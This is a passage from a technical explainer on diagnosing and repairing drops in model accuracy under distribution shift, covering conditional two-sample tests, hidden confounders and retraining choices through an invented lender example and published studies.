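The paper reports using 25 simulated datasets, but 25 datasets can't produce a rate of 0.26, while 50 could produce all six rates. Either way, the estimates are rough, and the 0.56 has an interval of 0.42 to 0.70. SHIFT also detected harm more reliably than it identified the subgroup affected. It recovered the true subgroup with 73.7% accuracy for the concept shift and only 41.9% for the covariate shift.

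Two studies with real data show how much larger the drop in accuracy can be in a subgroup than on average. In one, a neural network trained on census data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, but by 19.4% in a subgroup that held 50.6% of the Louisiana data. In the other, a model that predicted hospital readmissions was 6.1% less accurate at a second hospital, but 15.4% less accurate in a subgroup with 41.8% of that hospital's patients.

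If SHIFT finds a harmed subgroup, a second stage tests whether a change in only a few inputs could explain the harm. The null hypothesis is that the proposed explanation is adequate, so SHIFT flags an input when the test does *not* reject that explanation. With little data, the test will reject few explanations, and SHIFT may flag many irrelevant inputs. In the hospital study, the leading candidate for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently.

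### Testing Y given X directly

The methods so far ask whether the model's errors changed. The lender can also test whether the outcomes themselves changed among applicants with the same inputs:

P_ref(Y | X = x) = P_cur(Y | X = x) for every x.

Statisticians call this a conditional two-sample test. The lender can use the default label as Y, or the model's loss if it wants to focus on harm. If P(Y | X) and the model are unchanged, so is the distribution of the loss at each input.

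When X is only employment type, the test simply compares the error rates of salaried borrowers in the two periods, then those of the self-employed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 38% at the 5% level, the lender needs about 430 self-employed borrowers from each period.

With continuous inputs, hardly any two borrowers match, so a change in P(Y | X) is much harder to detect. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove a limit on tests for such a change in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every possible pair of continuous distributions with the same P(Y | X). Then it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for every pair in which P(Y | X) differs. A lender could do as well by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. The result holds for any sample size, even if every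 variable stays within a known range.

An artificial example shows why. Suppose the lender records incomes to ten decimal places, and borrowers whose income ends in an odd digit default more often. If nearly all incomes ended in an even digit in the reference period and nearly all end in an odd digit now, the default rate will have risen at every income level. Yet P(Y | X) is unchanged, because each exact income carries the same risk as before. In a sample where no income occurs twice, this covariate shift looks the same as a real concept shift, so a test that must avoid false alarms on the covariate shift can't detect the concept shift.

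Lee and colleagues derive the theorem from Shah and Peters's earlier theorem on conditional independence. No similar theorem holds for testing the inputs alone, because a permutation test controls false alarms without any assumption about the distributions and can still detect many shifts.

In practice, the lender rules out the odd-digit explanation by assuming that similar applicants have similar risks. This smoothness assumption makes a useful test possible. Grouping incomes into bands also works if neither the risk at a given income nor the mix of incomes within each band matters much. More formal methods assume that the analyst can accurately estimate quantities such as the importance weights or the average outcome at each input. Because of the theorem, the lender can't avoid such assumptions by collecting more data.

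### A weighted classifier test

One solution is to extend the domain classifier. If the lender weights the reference cases to match the current inputs, the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes should also match, unless P(Y | X) has changed. Lee and colleagues therefore train a second classifier that sees both X and Y. One part of the data trains this classifier, a second estimates the weights, and a third tests the result. Using the lender's labels, the test statistic is

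√m × (A_cur + A_ref − 1) / √(V_cur + V_ref),

where m is the number of test cases from each period. A_cur is the share of current test cases that the classifier labels "current". A_ref is the weighted share of reference cases that it labels "reference", and the two V terms are the sample variances of the quantities being averaged. If P(Y | X) is unchanged, A_cur and A_ref add up to 1 on average, so a statistic above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

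In case C, with the loss as Y, the best possible classifier has a weighted accuracy of only 52%, because the loss differs between the two periods only for self-employed borrowers, and by just eight points. Even with perfect weights, the lender would need roughly 2,400 test cases from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing self-employed borrowers directly would take far fewer cases, but the lender would have to know in advance to check that group.

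The test's validity depends heavily on the estimated weights. Lee and colleagues require the error in the weights to shrink faster than it normally would with a simple, correctly specified model. To compensate, they estimate the weights on 80% of the cases left after training the classifier and test on only 20%. Cross-fitting then puts each of those cases in the test set in turn.

### Conditional independence tests

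If P(Y | X) has not changed, that means the period adds no information about the outcome once the lender knows an applicant's inputs. Statisticians have developed many tests of this property, called conditional independence.

The generalized covariance measure, by Shah and Peters, is among the easiest to understand. The lender pools the two periods and fits one model that predicts the outcome from the inputs and another that predicts the period. The second is a domain classifier. For each case, the lender multiplies the two prediction errors:

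R = [ Y − predicted Y ] × [ period − predicted period ].

If current borrowers default more than their inputs suggest, R is positive on average. The test statistic is the average of R divided by its standard error. Increases in risk for some applicants can cancel decreases for others, as they can in the concept part. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, mainly the spread of the outcomes changed. With a sample size of 2,000, this test flagged a change only 4% of the time, while a more elaborate version, the projected covariance measure, flagged one every time.

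Most of these tests assume that the number of cases from each period is random, but a lender usually fixes it in advance. Lee and colleagues solve this by drawing slightly smaller, random sample sizes and discarding the surplus cases. With 2,000 cases from each period, they keep 3,785 of the 4,000 under their standard formula and 3,930 under a more exact one.

The effect of this adjustment depends on the test. In one simulation with no concept shift, a fast kernel-based test called RCIT raised a false alarm 50% of the time without the adjustment and 4.8% with it. The generalized covariance measure performed well either way. For another method, WGSC, the adjustment raised the false alarm rate to between 25% and 28% when it used random forests. A lender should check the test it plans to use.

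### A rank-sum test

A third approach ranks current cases against weighted reference cases. In Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, each case receives a score that estimates

V(x, y) = P_ref(y | x) / P_cur(y | x).

A low score means the outcome was less likely in the reference period than it is now for someone with the same inputs. The lender can estimate the score by training two domain classifiers, one on X and Y and the other on X alone, and dividing the density ratio from one by the density ratio from the other.

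Each current test case then gets its own batch of reference cases. Its rank U is the share of the batch's total weight, including the current case itself, that belongs to cases with lower scores, with ties broken at random. If P(Y | X) has not changed and the weights are right, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With K current test cases, the statistic is

T = √(12K) × (½ − average U),

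because a uniform variable has a variance of 1/12. If 200 current cases have an average rank of 0.45, T is 2.45 and the p-value is about 0.007. In case C, with perfect scores and large batches, the average rank would be 0.47, and the lender would need about 570 current test cases for an 80% chance of detection.

Bad weights cause false alarms, while bad scores only reduce the test's power. Hu and Lei ran a simulation without concept shift, using batches of five reference cases and weights from a random forest. The false-alarm rate was 10% with 200 current cases and 78% with 5,000. With the true weights, it stayed close to 5%. More data made the test sensitive to smaller errors in the weights, and the random forest's weights did not improve enough to offset this. A random forest can be a good choice for detecting a change in the inputs and still give weights that invalidate this test.

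Chen and Lei use the doubly robust correction mentioned earlier to reduce the problem. In their simulation with 500 inputs and 2,000 cases per sample for the test itself, the uncorrected test raised a false alarm 25% of the time and the corrected test 7.6%. With five inputs, neither version raised too many false alarms, but the correction improved power. With 500 cases per sample, the corrected test detected the change 84% of the time, compared with 50% for the uncorrected test.

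The result can also depend on the random split, so two analysts who apply the rank-sum test to the same loans may get different p-values. Hu and Lei recommend repeating the test with many random splits and doubling the median p-value, which gives a valid result.

### How the tests perform

Lee and colleagues compared these tests on simulated data with ten inputs. In a strong-shift version, four inputs moved by one standard deviation each, which corresponds to a domain AUC of 0.92 and an effective share of only 1.8%. In a milder version, they cut off the extremes so that no weight could become very large. The table shows how often each test detected a concept shift with a sample size of 2,000.

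| Test | Strong input shift | Mild input shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted classifier | 9% | 99% |
| Hu and Lei's rank-sum test | 69% | 100% |
| Chen and Lei's corrected version | 67% | 99% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 70% | 93% |

At this sample size, all four had false alarm rates between 2% and 6%. With a sample of 200, the weighted classifier's rate was 22% even under the mild shift. A lender with little overlap between its periods may therefore learn almost nothing from this test, whatever the result.

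Lee and colleagues also used two real datasets: 53,940 diamonds described by six inputs, and 21,263 superconducting materials described by 81. They drew repeated samples of 200 to 2,000 cases, choosing the second group so that its inputs differed from the first group's. On the diamonds, most of the weight-based tests kept false alarms close to 5%, and their power grew with the sample size. Results differed little between weights from ordinary logistic regression and weights from a more flexible kernel version.

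With weights from ordinary logistic regression, several tests raised too many false alarms on the superconductor data, especially those based on classifiers. Kernel logistic regression reduced the false alarms considerably. The conditional independence tests were less affected, although false alarms from the generalized covariance measure increased with the sample size. For 2,000 cases, RCIT took about 0.2 seconds and the classifier test with kernel weights took about seven seconds. Two conditional kernel tests that need no weights took more than five minutes.

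These results are probably optimistic for a lender. The inputs were real, but the researchers drew the outcomes independently of them, so price did not depend on a diamond's size. In a loan portfolio, the outcome depends on the inputs, and a test has to distinguish a change in that relationship from the relationship itself.

When two sets of estimated weights lead to different test results, it can be hard to tell which result is right, as in Hu and Lei's experiment with noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They split 1,503 measurements into groups, mainly by air speed, and then removed speed from the inputs. With batches of five, the median p-value was below 0.001 with weights from logistic regression and 0.41 with weights from a neural network. Hu and Lei trust the neural network more because it was better at telling the groups apart. But if speed affects noise, removing it could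 have created a real difference in P(Y | X), so the logistic regression result may be the correct one.

A lender can check a test on its own data before relying on it. Hu and Lei randomly split the same measurements in half and resampled one half to change the distribution of its inputs but not P(Y | X). Their test gave a false alarm in 4.8% to 7.4% of repetitions. The lender can do the same with its reference loans, resampling one half to resemble the current mix. If the test gives a false alarm much more than 5% of the time, an alarm on the current loans is not good evidence of concept shift.

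## Why an unexplained residual is not proof of decay

A test may correctly show that outcomes have changed among applicants with the same recorded inputs. This does not prove that the model has become worse on the same kinds of people, because applicants with identical records can differ in ways the lender did not record.

### Inputs that nobody recorded

In case A, the self-employed share rose from 20% to 50% and the error within each group stayed the same. If the lender had not recorded employment type, and the two groups looked alike on everything it did record, the domain AUC would be 0.50, every weight would be 1, and the reweighted reference error would stay at 14%. All six points of the rise in error would look like decay, and the lender could not tell case A from case B.

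If U is the unrecorded characteristic, the conditional error is itself an average:

e(x) = sum over u of P(u | x) × e(x, u).

The left side can rise because the model got worse on some kind of applicant, which changes e(x, u), or because a difficult kind is now more common among applicants with the same record, which changes P(u | x). The recorded data contain only the total. P(Y | X) usually changes either way, so a test that reports concept shift is right about the recorded inputs, but that result alone does not show that the model does worse on any given applicant.

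The four-point residual in case C could have the same explanation. Suppose the self-employed include shopkeepers, with an error rate of 20%, and freelancers, with an error rate of 60%. If freelancers' share of the self-employed rose from 25% to 45%, the group's error rate would rise from 30% to 38%, as in case C, without the model getting worse on either shopkeepers or freelancers.

In one of their census experiments, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as a feature. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The three-term split attributed the 6.3 points of this drop mentioned earlier to P(Y | X) and only 2.1 points to the two covariate terms. When they trained a new model on West Virginia data with education included, it was 70% accurate in Maryland.

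This shows that education was worth adding, but not how much of the original drop it explains, because the new model also uses education to make its predictions. An analyst would measure that by keeping the old model and adding education only to the domain classifier. If the residual then shrank, the difference in education would account for the part that disappeared.

Reweighting on a substitute for the missing variable removes part of the residual. Suppose the lender in case A did not record employment type, but 90% of self-employed applicants and 10% of salaried ones left the employer's telephone number blank. The share of applications with a blank number would rise from 26% to 50%. Reweighting on whether the number was blank, and nothing else, would raise the reference error from 14% to 17.2%, which explains 3.2 of the six points.

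*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden confounders, which are unrecorded causes of both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When a hidden confounder changes, P(X) and P(Y | X) can change together. The paper proves, under its assumed causal structure, that adding a variable informative about the confounder increases the measured shift in the inputs and reduces the measured concept shift. Adding the blank telephone box has the same effect on a small scale, raising the domain AUC from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowering the residual.

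Their experiments used public datasets on subjects such as income, hospital readmission and diabetes. Boosted trees given only the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome averaged 81.2% accuracy on familiar groups and 69.9% on new ones, a gap of 11.3 points. With all available inputs, the gap was 8.2 points. A neural network's gap barely narrowed, from 10.8 to 10.4 points, so extra inputs do not always help much.

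Reddy and colleagues also measure concept shift by how much information a person's group adds about the outcome once the inputs are known. This measure is about 2 on most of the datasets, but it cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so these values are not reliable estimates of the size of concept shift.

The lender can't test for a variable it doesn't have, but it can work out how large the variable's effect would need to be to explain the residual. For a hidden yes-or-no characteristic, the change in the share of customers who have it, multiplied by the difference in error rate between the two groups, must equal the residual. If the error rates differ by 20 points, a four-point residual requires the share to have moved by 20 points. Loan officers may know whether their customers could have changed that much without anyone noticing. Causal inference researchers use similar sensitivity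 analyses to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

### How the choice of representation moves the blame

Even when nothing is missing from the raw data, the result depends on how the analyst represents the data to the domain classifier. Cai and colleagues show this with satellite images that a neural network classifies by land or building use. The training images date from before 2013. The new images date from 2016 or later and come from a different mix of world regions.

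They compared ordinary training with domain-adversarial training, which pushes the network towards features that can't be used to tell old images from new ones. They applied the three-term split to the features in each network's second-to-last layer.

| Source of the drop in accuracy | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of features, training to shared | 2.82 points | 0.25 points |
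| Relationship between features and labels | −0.04 points | 5.29 points |
| Mix of features, shared to new | 4.62 points | 1.49 points |
| Total | 7.40 points | 7.03 points |

Both networks lost about seven points on the same new images. The split attributes the ordinary network's whole loss to a changed mix, but most of the domain-adversarial network's loss to a changed relationship. Both middle terms have a standard error of 0.40 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Domain-adversarial training made the network's features for old and new images more alike, but images with similar features then had different labels in the two periods. A lender would get the same effect by merging "salaried" and "self-employed" into a single category. The mix would stop changing, and the error within the merged category would rise.

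The size of the residual depends on which inputs the lender uses to compare applicants. Putting every applicant in the same category makes the whole drop residual, while including the application date leaves no overlap between the periods, so the lender can't calculate a residual. The deployed model's own inputs are a sensible starting point, and the lender should name the inputs it used whenever it reports a residual.

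### Faults in how the inputs are measured

A recording fault can produce both kinds of shift at once. Suppose the invented lender's applicants are still 80% salaried and 20% self-employed, with the same risk of default, but a new form selects "salaried" by default and half of the self-employed leave it unchanged. The recorded mix moves to 90/10. If the model misclassifies 60% of the wrongly recorded applicants, the overall error rises from 14% to 17%. Reweighting to the recorded mix lowers the reference error to 12%, so the lender would attribute a two-point improvement to covariate shift and find a five-point residual.

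In the readmission study by Singh and colleagues, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both kinds of shift, and that variable had a fault of this type. A real difference between the two hospitals' patients would also have been a plausible explanation, because one hospital was academic and the other served many disadvantaged patients.

After the researchers extracted this input the same way at both hospitals, the test for a subgroup harmed by covariate shift was no longer significant. They report this for the covariate test only, so the correction does not show that the concept shift was also an artefact. If an input is flagged for both kinds of shift, that is a good reason to check the extraction code, but a hidden confounder could produce the same pattern.

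The decision to record something can change too. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes changes in which measurements a patient's record contains and how long it has been since the last visit. Suppose doctors used to order a blood test only for patients who looked ill, and now order it for everyone. Having a test result on record is then no longer a sign of illness. Patients' health and its relationship to survival may be the same as before, but the recorded inputs and the risk associated with a given record have changed. A lender would face the same problem if it began asking every applicant for bank statements after years of asking only those it had doubts about.

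### Real decay that looks like covariate shift

The opposite mistake hides decay. In the calibration example, the overconfident domain classifier gave a reweighted error of 28% for a 50/50 mix. The current error in case C is 24%, so with those weights the model would seem to have improved by four percentage points when it has decayed by four.

Overfitting can hide decay by chance. Suppose the domain classifier in case B memorises the reference cases and gives a few of them very large weights, so that the effective sample size falls to 50. The correct reweighted error is 14%, but the estimate's standard error is almost five percentage points. About 11% of the time, the estimate would reach 20% or more and hide all the decay. It is about as likely to err in the other direction and exaggerate the decay.

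A variable that records the consequences of an outcome can hide decay even in a very large sample. Suppose the model in case B predicts that everyone will repay, so every error is a default. Suppose also that the lender reweights on a flag for loans sent to debt collectors, and that the collectors receive every defaulted loan. The flagged share then rises from 14% to 20%, so reweighting raises the reference error to 20% and leaves no residual. The lender should use only variables whose values it knew when the model made its prediction.

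Poor overlap can also hide decay. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* examines supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the sales-level data, three of the six inputs had no overlap between the training and test periods. In the item-level data, six of the seven had none, including the product and the customer, because new products and trading partners had entered the system. No weights can make the old records resemble the new ones on all those inputs. An analyst might blame any loss of accuracy on unfamiliar products, although familiar ones might have become harder to predict too. Removing the identifiers could restore some overlap, but the analyst would then be treating different products as the same.

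A lender can check for both errors by simulating the outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) takes real patient characteristics from intensive-care units in several US hospitals and adds artificial outcomes, so the researchers know a model's true error at each hospital. The lender could keep its real applications from both periods and draw artificial defaults from one fixed risk formula. The residual should then be close to zero. If the lender then raises the risk in the current period by a known amount, the residual should show the resulting rise in error. This test exposes bad weights and poor overlap, but it exposes a missing variable only if the lender builds one into the simulation.

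### When the outcome and a few inputs change together

Some shifts fit neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, define a sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a small set of inputs S change together while the rest keep their old distribution:

P_cur(other inputs | S, Y) = P_ref(other inputs | S, Y).

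In one example, a company's customers begin to leave more often in some states and less often in others. Within each state, the customers who leave still resemble those who left before, and the customers who stay still resemble those who stayed before.

The researchers simulated such a shift with Israeli COVID-19 test records. In the original data, 40% of younger people and 40% of older people tested positive. In the shifted data, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did, as if a new variant were more harmful to older people. The age mix did not change. The researchers then estimated the resulting change in accuracy without using labels from the shifted data.

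| Method | Estimated change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Covariate-shift weights (KLIEP) | 1.6 points |
| Label-shift weights | 26.3 points |
| Sparse-joint-shift weights | 16.7 points |
| True change | 15.5 points |

KLIEP, one of the direct weighting methods, uses only the inputs. It could detect that most of the inputs had changed, but it assumed that people with the same inputs were as likely to test positive as before. An analyst relying on it would have had an unexplained residual of almost 14 points. The label-shift method assumed that people who tested positive had the same characteristics as before, but more of them were now old.

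The residual is real, because the chance of a positive result had risen for people with the same inputs. But it does not mean the disease looked different in those who had it. A lender with current labels can distinguish these cases by training separate domain classifiers for salaried defaulters, salaried repayers, self-employed defaulters and self-employed repayers. If none of them beats chance, the other inputs probably have the same relationship to default within each employment group, and only the groups' sizes and default rates have changed. Defaulters are usually few, so a classifier may fail to beat chance only because it has too little data.

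Chen and colleagues also tested their method on real census data. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error, in percentage points, in the estimated change in accuracy.

| Prediction task | Compared across | Sparse joint shift | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | States | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | States | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | Years | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

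Without current labels, the method works only if few inputs change and the others contain enough information to infer how the outcome changed. Its errors generally grew as more inputs shifted. When only the outcome proportions changed, it did slightly worse than the method designed for that case.

### How often concept shift dominates

If concept shift caused most real drops in performance, a large residual would be more believable as evidence of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the three-term split to 169 pairs of datasets in which a model lost more than eight points of accuracy. In 87.2% of the pairs, P(Y | X) accounted for over half the loss. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) These are six of their examples:

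| Prediction task | Change | Loss of accuracy | Share due to P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
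| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the main reason is missing variables, such as economic and political conditions that differ between places. If so, many of these concept shifts are like the one between West Virginia and Maryland, and would shrink if the data included more about each person.

Some of the same researchers reached similar conclusions in later studies. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the same paper, extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again found concept shift the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,650 pairs formed from US states and three prediction tasks, and concluded that the shifts were mainly in P(Y | X). However, its charts show only the 500 pairs per task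 with the largest P(Y | X) terms, which makes concept shift look dominant.

Zeng and colleagues also gave their models a Wikipedia description of each state's economy, which is a rough test of the missing-variable explanation. With a few labelled cases from the new state, adding the description raised the average F1-score for public insurance by 1.4 points but worsened predictions about moving house. The missing information may therefore matter, but a general description of the state does not reliably supply it.

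These studies are not independent confirmation. They rely heavily on the same US census data and the same three-term split, and Hongseok Namkoong, who helped invent that split, is an author of all of them.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a different result in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which tested 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks. Models lost more accuracy where the outcome proportions had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), but the loss had no clear relationship to the paper's measures of concept shift or covariate shift. An exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift, rather than concept shift, might drive the rest of the loss.

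The correlation with outcome proportions does not show whether P(Y | X) changed, because more defaults can come from a riskier mix of applicants or from higher risk among applicants with the same inputs. The result also depends on how researchers divide the data. Gardner and colleagues often divided people by a recorded characteristic. In their home-loan task, for instance, they separated borrowers by an outside estimate of their risk, which changes the mix by design. In comparisons between states, the inputs leave out local conditions. When Liu and colleagues divided five widely used datasets by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group, so P(Y | X) was probably similar across groups.

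Lenders usually compare two periods in the same market, but there is little evidence about such comparisons. Only one of the six examples involved change over time, and that change was mostly covariate shift. In Chen and colleagues' insurance comparison across years, however, covariate-shift weights were typically off by five points. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the covariate terms of the three-term split can include decay among cases that used to be rare. In medicine, the Michigan infection model ranked patients no worse after a year, but one model cannot show how often medical relationships change.

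*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests for covariate shift assume P(Y | X) has not changed. A hospital can detect a change in the inputs without that assumption, but needs it to call the change pure covariate shift. Checking the assumption requires outcome data, and neither the 87% figure nor the results of Gardner and colleagues can replace that check.

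### Images and text

Findings from tabular data probably overstate how common concept shift is in image recognition. Liu and colleagues argue that a photograph or a passage of text usually contains most of the information needed to label it, whereas a row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income. People who label photographs of dogs also tend to agree, wherever they live. The ordinary satellite network fits this argument, since almost none of its loss came from concept shift, but it is a single case.

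How to interpret a residual depends on what the label means. A comment that moderators accepted last year may break this year's rules, so P(Y | X) can change even though the text contains everything the moderators saw. When a model predicts from a chest scan whether a patient will die within five years, its input omits the patient's income, other illnesses and future treatment. A change in any of these can produce a residual even if the model uses the scan as well as before.

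## Choosing a repair from the diagnosis

The invented lender misclassifies a fifth of its applicants in both case A and case B. A finding of covariate shift helps identify which repair is likely to work, but it doesn't make the error rate acceptable, because the errors harm the lender and its customers whatever their cause.

| Finding | Likely repair | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hard but familiar cases are more common | Retrain with importance weights, or accept a lower benchmark | Enough old cases of that kind |
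| Many current cases are of a kind that was rare or absent | Collect labels for them and retrain | Time for their outcomes to arrive |
| Conditional errors have risen | Recalibrate, add inputs or retrain on recent cases | Recent labels |
| The pipeline or the served model has a fault | Fix the fault | Access to the raw data and code |

Cai and colleagues match the terms of their three-term split to repairs in much the same way. Some drops in performance need two repairs. In case C, if the lender restores the old error rate of 30% among the self-employed, its overall error falls from 24% to 20%. The other six points of the increase come from the change in mix and will remain.

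### Accepting a lower benchmark

If a new mix looks permanent, Wang recommends building it into the benchmark for regular monitoring. In case A, the lender would then compare each month's error with 20% instead of 14%, and would not have to keep investigating the same shift.

The adjusted benchmark can keep rising with the error rate. If the self-employed share later rose to 80%, both would reach 26%. The model would never breach the benchmark, although its error rate had almost doubled since approval. The lender should therefore also set a fixed limit on the actual error rate. Wang's diagnosis has the same problem, because it stops once a change in inputs explains the fall in KS, even if the model now separates borrowers poorly.

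Changing how the lender uses the model may help more than changing the model. Wang suggests reviewing the cut-off score and approval strategy for each segment. For example, the lender could ask a loan officer to check self-employed applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off.

### Retraining with weights

Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment on census data in which people aged 25 or under were over-represented. Most people that young are still in school, so their employment status is easier to predict. The model was 69% accurate on the general population. Retraining on the same data, with weights that corrected the age mix, raised accuracy to 80%.

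Weighting doesn't always help this much. Under covariate shift, the best prediction for a given input is the same in the old mix as in the new one, so weighting can improve a model only if the model traded accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others, or fitted some groups poorly.

Suppose another lender's model can't distinguish salaried from self-employed applicants. In one income band, 40% of the salaried and 70% of the self-employed default, and the model has to make the same prediction for both.

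| Prediction for everyone in the band | Error on the old mix (80/20) | Error on the new mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay | 46% | 55% |
| Will default | 54% | 45% |

Training on the old mix produces the first prediction, and training with weights produces the second. Weighting cuts the error on the new mix by ten percentage points. But a model with each applicant's employment type as an input could predict repayment for the salaried and default for the self-employed, which would lower the error to 35%.

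Weighting can't improve a model whose predictions are already the best possible for its inputs. An earlier version of the invented lender's model gave correct default risks of 10% for salaried applicants and 30% for the self-employed. Retraining it with any weights would produce the same risks and 20% error in case A. To reduce that error, the lender would need inputs that reveal more about the self-employed, such as their tax returns.

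The lender can find out which situation it is in before current outcomes arrive by training a weighted candidate model and comparing its reweighted error with the old model's on reference cases that neither model was trained on. This comparison is only as reliable as the weights. Weighted training also needs a reasonable effective sample size, as Maia Polo and Vicente's experiments showed.

### Collecting labels for new kinds of cases

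In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under. It was 66% accurate on the general population. Weighting could not help, because the training data contained no older people. The domain classifier relied most on age, which indicated that the researchers needed to collect data from older people. A new model trained on more people, of all ages, was 73% accurate. Part of that gain may have come from the larger sample rather than the wider age range.

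The three-term split gave some indication of which repair would work. When the training data included nobody over 25, most of the drop was in the third term, which suggested collecting new data. When the training data included people of all ages, the first term was larger, and Cai and colleagues took this as a sign that reweighting might be enough. The lender should also check the overlap directly. If the reference data contain few or no cases like the new ones, the lender needs new labels.

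New labels are expensive for a lender because it has to make the loans and wait for the outcomes. The lender with too few delivery drivers in its data would need outcomes for about 320 of them to measure an error rate of about 30% to within five percentage points. Training a model on drivers would probably take more. Wang suggests monitoring a new segment separately in the meantime and, if it is large enough to matter, giving it its own cut-off or temporarily limiting the number of loans. If the segment becomes a stable part of the business, it may need its own benchmark or model.

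### Repairing changed conditional errors

A residual can come from an extraction fault or a missing variable, so the lender should check for both before retraining. Retraining on faulty inputs fits the model to the fault, and its predictions will go wrong again when someone corrects the data.

Recalibration is the smallest change to the model itself. The lender keeps the model's ranking of applicants and adjusts the probabilities to match recent outcomes. For example, if the odds of default have doubled for everyone, a predicted risk of 10% should become 18%, and 30% should become 46%. This adjustment requires estimating only one number, so it needs far fewer recent labels than training a new model.

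Recalibration won't reverse a fall in AUC or KS if the lender applies one increasing curve to all scores, because both measures depend only on the ranking. Wang lists recalibration as a possible response to an unexplained fall in KS, but it could raise KS only if the lender adjusted segments differently, in a way that changed the ranking of applicants across them. Recalibration may not improve the error rate either. In the example of doubled odds, both adjusted risks are still below 50%, so a model that predicts the more likely outcome would make the same predictions as before. The new probabilities would still help the lender set interest rates.

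If the ranking has worsened, the lender needs new inputs or a new model. Adding education to the West Virginia employment model described earlier made it more accurate in Maryland without any training data from there. Cai and colleagues note that collecting an extra variable often costs less than collecting enough data to train a model for the new population. Adding a variable works only if the outcome has a similar relationship to the full set of inputs in both populations.

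Retraining only on recent data discards old data that may still be valid. In case C, the old loans to salaried borrowers are as informative as ever, and only the old loans to self-employed borrowers are out of date.

### Full and targeted retraining

Singh and colleagues compared full and targeted retraining on a neural network that predicts who has public health insurance. They had 3,166 records from Nebraska, where the network was trained, and 12,000 from Louisiana, where it did worse. Their SHIFT procedure found a subgroup with a large drop in accuracy and identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. Another method for ranking variables identified employment instead.

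The researchers tried three repairs. Two retrained the model for everyone, one on all variables and the other on the employment variables alone. The third, a targeted update, changed the model only for the subgroup SHIFT had found, and only with respect to demographic variables. The table gives each model's AUC, multiplied by 100, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original did badly | Subgroup where the full retrain did badly |
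|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | – |
| Full retrain | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Employment variables only | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) | – |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

All three repairs improved the overall AUC. The full retrain helped the original subgroup almost as much as the targeted update did, but in another subgroup its AUC was 41.8, worse than random guessing. The targeted update scored 66.4 there.

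The evidence for the targeted update is weaker than these two figures suggest. Their intervals are wide and overlap, as do the intervals for the overall AUC. The researchers also chose the last subgroup because the full retrain had done badly in it, and they report no subgroup chosen because the targeted update had done badly. The study does show that a new model can do better on average and still work poorly for one group, so a lender should compare candidate models by subgroup before replacing the current one.

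### Testing the replacement on the old population

A model that suits the new mix may do worse on the old one. In the income band described above, switching the prediction from "will repay" to "will default" reduces the error on the new mix but raises it from 46% to 54% on the old mix. This matters if the old mix might return, or if some branches still have it.

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the example of a medical imaging model from one hospital that developers update with data from another hospital's new scanners. The update must not harm patients at the first hospital. The researchers prove the following limit on how much the average loss can change on the old population:

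change in loss on the old population ≤ G_old + G_new + D + C

- G_old and G_new are the differences between each model's loss on its own training sample and its loss on the population that the sample came from.
- D is the difference between the old model's loss on the old sample and the new model's loss on the new sample.
- C is the difference between the new model's losses on the two populations.

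In the income band, with very large samples, G_old and G_new are close to zero. D is 46% − 45% = 1 point, and C is 54% − 45% = 9 points. The limit is therefore 10 points, and the actual change is 8.

Calculating C directly would require labels from the old population, so Anjidani and colleagues estimate it from the distance between the two sets of inputs and from how strongly the model's loss responds to small changes in an input. Their simpler "gate score", meant for approving or rejecting an update, combines this estimate with the average difference between the two models' outputs on new cases.

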